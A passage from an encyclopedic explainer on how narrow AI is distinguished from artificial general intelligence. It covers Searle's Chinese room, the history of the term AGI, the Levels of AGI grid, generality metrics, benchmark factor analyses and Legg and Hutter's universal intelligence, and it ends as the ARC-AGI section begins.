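# Artificial general intelligence and narrow AI: how the line is drawn, and where assistants that hear, see and speak fall

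## Where the terms narrow, weak, strong and general come from

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that is competent at only one task or a few closely related ones, however good it is at them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is competent across a wide range of mental tasks, usually measured against humans. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree on how wide the range has to be, how well a system has to perform across it, and what test would establish that a system is AGI.

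A chess engine is a standard example of narrow AI. It takes a position, searches possible continuations and returns a move. The best engines beat every human player at chess but can't do anything else.

Suppose someone points a phone camera at a chessboard and asks an AI assistant aloud who is winning. The assistant names the opening and explains why the black knight cannot move. When the conversation turns to other things, it guesses the age of the wooden set and helps write a message to the opponent. It may also misread a square or recommend an illegal move, mistakes a chess engine would not make.

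The assistant is hard to classify. It handles far more subjects than the engine but plays worse chess. People could count everything it does as a single task, conversation, or as hundreds of tasks. Its ease with a new subject may come from an ability to learn, or only from the enormous amount of text its developers used to build it. If the app passes the position to a chess engine and reads out the result, it is unclear whether the assistant can play chess at all.

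### Mind, range and level

"Strong" and "weak" describe whether a machine has a mind, "general" and "narrow" describe how many kinds of task it can do, and "human-level" describes how well it does them. People often use all five terms as though they marked points on one scale.

The terms "weak" and "strong" concern whether a computer can have a mind. The philosopher John Searle drew the contrast in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). According to weak or "cautious" AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating and testing hypotheses. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. Searle argued against strong AI but had no objection to weak AI.

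His example of strong AI was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although this isn't stated in the story, because Schank's group had given it a description of how restaurant visits usually go. Supporters claimed that the program understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories.

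Searle replied with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook for matching some shapes with others. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story and questions, and the shapes he hands back are answers. The rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

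The "systems reply" is that the man is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply can argue that the man now contains a subsystem that understands Chinese, alongside his English, but Searle thought this assumed what was in dispute. Philosophers still disagree about whether the reply succeeds.

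For the line between narrow and general AI, however, the way Searle set up the argument matters more than its outcome. The claims of strong AI were about Schank's program, which was extremely narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* makes the same point with chess, since on the strong view a suitably programmed computer really does play chess intelligently. So a system can be narrow and, if strong AI is right, have a mind. People can at least try to measure a machine's range and level of performance, but no such measurement will show whether it is "strong" in Searle's sense, because he stipulated that the behaviour in the room was flawless.

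A system's level of ability is separate from its breadth. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), the science journalist George Musser writes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but barely articulate. Musser also quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are wondering whether a machine is conscious.

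### How AGI got its name

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that historians of the term cite is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. It warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could each destabilise relations between armed states. Gubrud's abstract describes the work as a poster for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, where AI researchers would not necessarily have looked.

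Gubrud meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. What mattered was whether they could replace human brains at work. (When Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, quote the definition, they leave out the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound broader than it was.)

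Gubrud expected machines to go beyond the human level. He argued that even a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would probably outdo people, because it would not tire, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. The confusion between "general" and "superhuman" therefore has a reasonable basis, since someone can distinguish the two ideas and still think that general intelligence would quickly lead to superhuman intelligence.

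The phrase caught on through a different route. In the early 2000s, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad capabilities at or beyond the human level. Goertzel thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date it to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel learned of that paper some years later. Legg suggested only the name at this point, and the definition came with the book.

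Accounts differ on when Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006) was published. Goertzel remembers 2005, but the publisher's record lists 30 November 2006 for the hardcover and a copyright year of 2007, the year most people cite.

Burnell and colleagues quote the book's definition of an AGI as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was created. Unlike Gubrud's definition, this one doesn't compare the system to humans or mention jobs, and it requires the system to be able to learn after it is built. A system that could already do every industrial and military task of its day, but could not learn anything new, would nearly meet Gubrud's definition but fail the book's.

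In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel contrasted general intelligence with "what might be called 'narrow AI'", meaning programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving or theorem-proving. They wrote that most of the field was concerned with such programs, and granted that some were extremely successful.

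The wording was probably not new. According to Goertzel, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" and "narrow AI" as opposites. Goertzel gives no date or text for this, so Kurzweil is the earliest user he identifies but may not have been the first. Kurzweil's pairing contrasted "strong", a word from Searle's question about minds, with "narrow", a word about range. This may partly explain why so many people still treat "weak" and "narrow" as synonyms.

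Goertzel and Pennachin disliked the term "strong AI" because its natural opposite is "weak AI", and it seemed needlessly insulting to call existing systems weak when Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was a strong chess player. "Strong AI" also already had a meaning in philosophy. "General" had the advantage of recalling the "g factor", the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel had reservations about this word too, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, and none will be totally general. On that view, generality comes in degrees, and any sharp line between narrow and general AI is a convention.

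At first, the term AGI referred to a research programme as much as to a machine. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a later volume on the field's foundations still defines it as research and development that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, including the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas. Asking whether AGI is here yet makes sense only if the term names a threshold rather than a research programme, and the people who first used it to name their field had little need to say exactly where that threshold lay.

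### The AI effect

The threshold is also hard to fix because people tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. This habit is called the "AI effect," and a popular version of the point, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," is known as Tesler's theorem.

Chess is the standard example. For decades people treated good chess as a mark of intelligence. When Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics answered that it had won by brute-force calculation, not by understanding the game. Similarly, speech recognition was once a core problem of AI research, but people came to regard it as ordinary engineering as it became reliable. The café assistant's speech recognition would have impressed researchers a few decades ago, but its users mostly notice it when it makes mistakes.

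Dropping chess as a test of intelligence after a machine had mastered it was a justified correction. In people, strong chess tends to come with other abilities, such as planning, concentration and the capacity to learn from books, so it seemed reasonable to take it as evidence of them. Deep Blue played strong chess without those abilities, so after 1997 skill at chess was plainly poor evidence of range in a machine. Some writers regard the AI effect as a bias, a way of reserving intelligence for humans by changing the tests. This view has some merit, and dropping a test merely because a machine has passed it, without a similar discovery about what the test fails to show, would be harder to defend.

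According to Musser, the field used to redraw the boundary after each advance to keep machines and humans apart, but the leading AI companies have lately been trying to remove it, as when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived. Companies have commercial reasons to set a low threshold for AGI, while pride may give sceptics a reason to set a high one.

### Models, systems and how people test them

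Most current claims about general AI concern language models and the products companies build on them. A *model* is a network of simple mathematical operations whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers. *Training* adjusts those numbers automatically, in small steps, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score on some task.

A language model is trained mainly on *next-token prediction*. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and it incurs a larger penalty the less probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Suppose the text reads "the bishop pins the" and the next word is "knight". The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a model that gave "knight" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.7, and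 one that gave it 0.05 incurs about 3.0. Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties over an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model can also write, by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers then usually train it further, for instance on examples of helpful answers.

Language models are hard to classify because their training task suggests a different category from what users can get them to do. Next-token prediction is a single task, like chess, so a classification by training task would group language models with chess engines. But Agüera y Arcas argues, in Musser's report, that next-token prediction is special, because predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, and because people can put almost any request into words.

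A *modality* is a kind of input or output, such as text, speech, images or video. The café assistant is multimodal because it takes in sound and pictures and answers in speech. Modality is separate from task, so a program that recognises only chess pieces in photographs and says their names aloud is still narrow, even though it uses two modalities.

The person in the café is talking to a *system*, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, memory and whatever else the developer has attached. The *harness* is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. It would send the chess position to an engine and bring back the move. Burnell and colleagues think that testers should evaluate the whole system, since companies often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may be hard to separate. They admit the uncomfortable consequence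 that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on the harness, rather as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator.

Such tests usually rely on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare one system with another or with human beings. A high score can mislead if the questions are public, because they may have been in the training text, a problem known as contamination, and the system may be repeating solutions instead of working them out. Burnell and colleagues therefore want testers to keep the questions private, vary their format and have an independent party check the results. They also warn that a system's results can vary widely when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps.

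## Breadth and level of performance as separate properties

If breadth and level are separate, a system needs two ratings. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI" that provides both. The rows rate performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The columns rate generality, which the paper defines as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

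| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator, compiler | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; the best language models on a few tasks | not yet achieved |
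| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | artificial superintelligence, not yet achieved |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, testers would compare a system's English prose with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, not of all adults. A general system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise it.

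### Disputed placements

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, and AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Both are clear cases of superhuman narrow AI, although it is slightly strange to give AlphaFold a percentile, because scientists usually establish a protein's structure by experiment and there is no large pool of adults who predict structures unaided. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper that assesses several ways of settling claims about AGI, credits the grid with treating generality explicitly, but also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification.

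The pocket calculator is harder to place. Musser called it superhuman but narrow, which seems right because it beats everyone at arithmetic. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they don't count it as AI, which makes Level 0 a different kind of category from the other five, which rate performance. This placement also fits badly with their principle that definitions should be based on what a system can do and not on how it works, since the obvious reason for denying that a calculator is AI is how it works.

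ChatGPT appears under "Emerging AGI". In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. The grid also lists these models under "Competent Narrow AI" for the few tasks they did well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) says that Morris and colleagues regarded current systems as competent narrow AI and not as any level of AGI, but their overall rating was Emerging AGI.

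The double entry follows from defining generality as the range of tasks on which a system clears some bar. The 2023 chatbots cleared a low bar on a very wide range of tasks, but a higher one only on essays and simple code. The same system can therefore be general at one level of performance and narrow at another, so either label is incomplete unless the level is named.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that such models were already AGIs. They regarded generality as the key property, and pointed out that the models could discuss many topics, perform many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle more than one modality and learn a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that generality must come with adequate performance, and that a model that can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. On their grid,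 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI corresponds to the Emerging level, many older definitions to Competent, and OpenAI's, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work, to Virtuoso. Some disputes about whether AGI exists are therefore about which level of performance the term requires.

The most capable current models are at least Emerging AGI on this scheme. Whether any has reached Competent AGI is unsettled, and better test scores alone will not settle it, because the grid does not list the tasks and Morris and colleagues decline to say what proportion a system must pass. They expect a very high percentage but probably not 100%, since people also perform unevenly. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues found that existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI still did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked the robust comparisons with human performance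 needed to work out the percentiles.

The choice of tasks could also make the Competent level much harder to reach than it sounds. A typical adult will be around the median on most everyday tasks that nearly all adults can do. But if the list includes translating contracts, reading X-rays and writing software, with each compared against people who have that skill, no individual human would qualify. A system could then have a wider range of abilities than any one person and still fall short of Competent AGI.

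### Generality as a matter of degree

The grid has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's likely impact requires knowing how general it is. A highly specialised system may do damage in its own field, for example, but is unlikely to cause trouble across many sectors at once. Above a null level, G.0, for systems that cannot perform a task in any domain, they propose five levels:

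- **G.1, single speciality:** the system masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the ability even to closely related ones.
- **G.2, task domain mastery:** it masters a set of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games.
- **G.3, multiple task domain mastery:** it works successfully across domains that call for different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones.
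- **G.4, majority task domain mastery:** it works successfully across most domains of human cognitive tasks.
- **G.5, fully general:** it can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo, which plays only Go, at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, because driving consists of several related tasks. They do not rate AlphaZero, but its three board games would suggest G.2. The two-column grid cannot record that difference between AlphaGo and AlphaZero. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both receive G.3. Claude scores higher on the paper's other three scales, which cover autonomy, power to affect its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can pursue, so a system can evidently improve a great deal without becoming more general on this scale.

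*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had earlier proposed a middle category. It kept the grid's rows but added a "Broad" column between Narrow and General, for diverse and complex tasks across multiple domains.

Both proposals improve on the two columns, but Morris and colleagues' definition of generality already allows for degrees, since a range of tasks can be any size. Measuring that range is the harder problem, because telling G.3 from G.4 requires counting the domains of human cognition and deciding, for instance, whether law is one domain or twenty. Some researchers take their list of domains from the psychology of human intelligence. The word "mastery" also brings performance back into a scale meant for breadth, and no percentiles define how much is enough, so a chatbot that gives mediocre advice on every subject could be near the top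 of the scale or near the bottom.

### Measuring generality by difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, define generality without dividing tasks into domains. Any person, animal or machine has limited resources and will fail at something, so they take full generality to mean success at everything up to some level of difficulty. A specialist, by contrast, solves some hard problems while failing at easier ones of a different kind.

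To apply the idea, testers plot difficulty, *h*, along the horizontal axis and the system's average success at that difficulty, *ψ(h)*, on the vertical axis, from 0 to 1. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫₀^∞ ψ(h) dh

The next step measures how far the successes extend towards the hard end, by weighting each one by its difficulty:

M = ∫₀^∞ h ψ(h) dh

Combining the two gives the spread, *S*, and generality, *Γ*, is its reciprocal:

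S = √(2M − Ψ²), Γ = 1/S

For a system that solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, 2M equals Ψ², so the spread is zero and generality is infinite. Another system with the same capability that also solves some harder tasks must fail at some easier ones. This raises M, so the spread grows and generality falls.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. The first system solves every task up to difficulty 4, half of those between 4 and 6, and none above 6. The second solves half the tasks at every difficulty. Their areas are 4 + (½ × 2) = 5 and ½ × 10 = 5, so they are equally capable. For the first system, M is 13, so its spread is √(26 − 25) = 1 and its generality is 1. For the second, M is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. On a test with equal numbers of tasks at each difficulty, both would score 50% despite the fivefold difference in generality.

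A user would notice the difference because the first system is predictable. Once it has solved a problem of difficulty 3.9, the user can trust it with anything easier. The café assistant is more like the second system, since it can explain why a knight is pinned but may then suggest an illegal move.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, rats, monkeys and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer systems had to supply the missing or next letter in a series. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions did very well on capability but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some difficult series that fitted their method, but not simple series with other kinds of pattern. On a separate benchmark, however, a group of simple learning programs had about the same capability as the human participants and higher generality.

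The metric's main weakness is that its results can depend on which measure of difficulty the testers choose. When the same researchers compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, a type of decision tree was the most general under one measure, and a support vector machine, a quite different method, was the most general under another. The problem is likely to be worse for AI assistants, since many tasks that people find trivial are hard for models, and vice versa. An assistant with uneven abilities may seem unpredictable when difficulty is measured by what people find hard, but quite orderly when the measure is based on how models learn.

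The curve also does not show why a system fails. The second system in the example might know half of all subjects perfectly, or know a little about every subject and be right half the time. Most people would call only the first case narrow, but both have the same curve. When every task in a test is a letter series, a high score shows only that the system performs consistently on letter series. Extending the metric to general AI would require a broad collection of tasks with difficulties on a common scale, so researchers would still have to decide which tasks to include.

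### Whether AI skills rise and fall together

People who do well on one cognitive test usually do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a common factor called *g*. If AI skills were correlated in the same way, a model's results on a few benchmarks would be a good guide to its results on the rest.

To measure how closely benchmarks agree in their ranking of models, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then look for the one score per model that accounts for as much of the variation in the table as possible. In principal component analysis, this score is called the first component, and the larger the share of variance it explains, the more closely the benchmarks agree. In human testing, according to Krakauer, the share is typically 40–60%.

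For AI models this share is usually higher, though estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component explains about half the variance in the data behind Epoch's index of AI capabilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the first component explained 79.4% across 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations from a public leaderboard in July 2026. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once. Krakauer's figure was 90%, from only 19 models and 5 benchmarks. These analyses differ in method as well as data, so the spread from 50% to 90% is not evidence of a trend.

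Benchmark scores also correlate across subjects. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's score on a mathematics test therefore predicts its coding scores nearly as well as its scores on other mathematics tests.

Some of this agreement arises because later models tend to be better than earlier ones at almost everything, so a table that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations even between unrelated skills. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. When Krakauer removed the linear trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor, and adjusting for date reduced that factor's share by 14.9 percentage points. A strong common factor remains in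 both cases. Zhu also points out that the adjustment removes real progress as well as any spurious correlation, since newer models do benefit from better data and methods.

One factor may not be enough. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 language models that found three factors, for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. Zhu cites another analysis, of 60 models, that found eight, and notes that the number depends heavily on the statistical rule for when to stop adding factors. His own test found one. But when he hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others, three factors did slightly better than one with the best-fitting methods, while one did better with other methods.

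Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, the first component explained only 64% of the variance, against 92% for those of 2023 and early 2024. But the later group contained only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. He also reports that after he removed the common factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general ability. That average is weak evidence, because all five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in the common factor, so removing it forces what is left of each model's scores to sum to roughly zero. Five such remainders with equal variance would have an average correlation of −0.25 whatever the models were like.

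Even a perfect common factor would not show that any model is general. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 on a language test and 2, 3 and 4 out of 100 on a test of spatial reasoning. The scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor explains all the variance, but none of the models can do spatial reasoning. The calculation doesn't reflect this because it first puts every benchmark on the same scale, which removes the information about how high the scores are.

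Some members of a population can also be very general even when the population has no strong common factor. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people a set of mazes and found that no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, yet some of those people were very general by the difficulty metric. A common factor describes how members of a population differ from one another, whereas generality in the sense that matters for AGI is a property of one system and doesn't depend on whether other systems exist.

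Scores could also rise together without any shared ability behind them because, as Krakauer notes, models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and their developers optimise them for known benchmarks. Zhu's main analysis also covered only text benchmarks. He excluded MMMU-Pro, the only one on his leaderboard that involved anything else, because too few models had a score. His 79.4% is therefore no evidence that a model that reads and reasons well can also interpret a picture or a tone of voice.

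### Narrow by training objective

The tests of breadth so far have all measured what a system can do. If systems were classified instead by the task they were trained on, language models would count as narrow, like chess engines, however many tasks they perform.

Agüera y Arcas replies that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system could not fully master it without general intelligence. To predict how any text will continue, a model would have to complete proofs, follow legal arguments and work out the diagnosis at the end of case notes. A system that mastered this one task could therefore do an unbounded set of others.

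This is a good answer to the argument from training. The number of objectives a system has is a poor measure of its breadth, because one objective can require far more than another.

However, the argument does not show that existing models are general, because it concerns a system that has mastered language. A model can become much better at prediction without getting near that point. Most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy to predict from grammar and common phrases, and a wrong digit in a long calculation adds little to the average penalty. An unbounded set of tasks can also leave out a great deal, just as the infinite set of even numbers contains no odd ones. It may omit skills that people rarely write about or cannot easily put into words. The training objective therefore does not establish whether or not a model is general, which can only be judged from its performance.

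### Narrow by human adjustment

Kriuk's independently published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes a different test, based on how much people have to adjust a system. The test counts hyperparameters, the settings that people choose because the system does not work them out from data, such as the size of the network, how fast training changes it and when training stops. Kriuk defines "artificial adaptive intelligence" as a stage between narrow and general AI. A system belongs to this stage to the extent that it needs no human-specified tunable hyperparameters while remaining competitive across a diverse range of tasks. He accepts that all existing systems still need some.

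Foundation models, the large models that companies adapt for many uses, do well on one part of this test, and Kriuk calls their coverage of tasks "triumphant". But his list of hyperparameters includes the prompt template, the settings for further training and the choice of which documents to retrieve, so people still adjust the system for each new use. The model also can't change its basic structure to suit a problem. Kriuk concludes that making models larger produces only "broader narrow intelligence".

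His test accounts for the work of adapting a model to a task, which benchmark scores leave out. If a company needs a team of engineers to do this for each job, the model is less flexible in practice than its scores suggest. But the test also seems to treat giving instructions as tuning. A human translator needs to know who the readers are and how formal to be, and we don't call the translator narrow for that. A workable version would have to distinguish telling a system what the user wants from compensating for its weaknesses, for example by trying twenty phrasings of a request until one works.

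Whether AI now needs more human adjustment also depends on whether that adjustment is counted per system or per task. Kriuk argues that dependence on people has grown with scale, since far more people build and run a frontier model in 2026 than built and ran a narrow model in 2016. But developers make most of the design choices for a frontier model once, and the model then serves a huge number of different tasks. A company with a hundred narrow models would have to make those choices a hundred times. So although human adjustment per system has risen, as Kriuk says, it has probably fallen per task. For many everyday requests, the only adjustment left is a sentence from the user.

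## Generality as the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks

Some researchers judge generality by how well a system learns unfamiliar tasks, rather than by how many tasks it can already do. A system that stored a skill for every task anyone has thought to test would cover an enormous range, but it could still fail at the next new task. When an assistant fulfills a one-sentence request, the user cannot tell whether it worked out how to do the task or already had the skill.

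In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, shows that a skilled system may need very little learning. A program can play a video game by finding the most similar situation in a huge table of recorded ones and copying the move stored with it. With enough entries, it could master any game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but it would fail in a situation unlike those in the table. Chollet concludes that developers can increase a system's skill with training data or hand-coded knowledge without making it any better at handling novelty.

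His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting to play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built the need to adapt into a mathematical definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Garry Kasparov, they point out, would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Their formula is:

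Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game, a puzzle or a simulated world.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, from 0 to 1.
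- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment. Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but we regard 10 as the intelligent answer.

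Suppose there were only three environments, with invented values for K. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward whenever it switches buttons. The third is chess.

| Environment | K | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Switching pays | 3 | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0 |
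| Chess | 10 | about 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores (0.25 × 0.8) + (0.125 × 0.6) = 0.275. The chess program scores about 0.001, although it plays perfectly. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that records which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

No one can calculate these scores for real agents, because no program can compute K for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define randomness in a similar way and then check sequences for as many regularities as they can. A test of intelligence could likewise use a sample of environments and a substitute for K that also counts running time. But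 Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

A more damaging objection is that the scores depend on the choice of "reference machine", the computer on which the programs run. A program's length depends on the language, so K changes with the machine. Suppose someone picks a machine with chess built in, so that K is 1 for chess, 6 for the first button game and 7 for the second. The chess program's score rises to 0.5 and the learner's falls to about 0.017, which reverses their ranking.

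Changing the machine alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) dropped the restriction to simple machines and studied AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under the original weights. They proved that other permissible weights can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that any computable behaviour can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under suitable weights. They did this by putting most of the weight on a world that gives no further reward once the agent departs from one chosen way of behaving. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

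*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that insisting on a natural reference machine only moves the problem. If a natural machine is, for example, one that other machines can simulate with short programs, someone must still choose the machine on which to measure the length of those programs.

Even with an agreed machine, the weights favour environments that few people care about. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a K above 100, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few with a K of 100 or less. An environment resembling a hospital job would surely have a K far above 100, so success in it would add almost nothing to the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

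The formula also does not settle the problem of stored skills. Legg and Hutter say they would accept a gigantic table of precomputed answers as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, because they judge an agent by how well it works. Their measure favors fast learning, since an agent that takes too long to understand an environment misses rewards, but it does not account for how much preparation the agent needed.

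### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its *priors* (what it starts with) and *experience* (what it goes through) into skill at a range of tasks. Tasks that differ more from anything in the system's past count for more. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at an unfamiliar card game, the one that ends up playing better is more intelligent by this definition.

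The mathematical version separates an intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. A method for training networks to play games would be the system, and a trained network that plays one game would be its skill program. Chollet thinks that people often credit the program with the intelligence of the process that produced it. When an engineer solves an IQ-test problem and writes the solution as code, only the engineer has shown any intelligence.

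Testers who compare machines with people must also account for what people know without being taught. Chollet uses Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology according to which humans are born with a few basic assumptions: objects hold together and persist, some things are agents with goals, small quantities can be compared and added, and space has a simple geometry. A fair test would draw on these assumptions and avoid words, cultural symbols and familiar games. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled exactly what is innate.

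This approach is attractive because it explains why a wide range of abilities seems less impressive when it is built up one task at a time than when it comes from learning. But *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), while accepting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. A physician who learns slowly but has mastered a great deal can still be better at diagnosis than a student who learns quickly.

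### How ARC-AGI measures learning

Chollet's paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so remembering old answers should not help.

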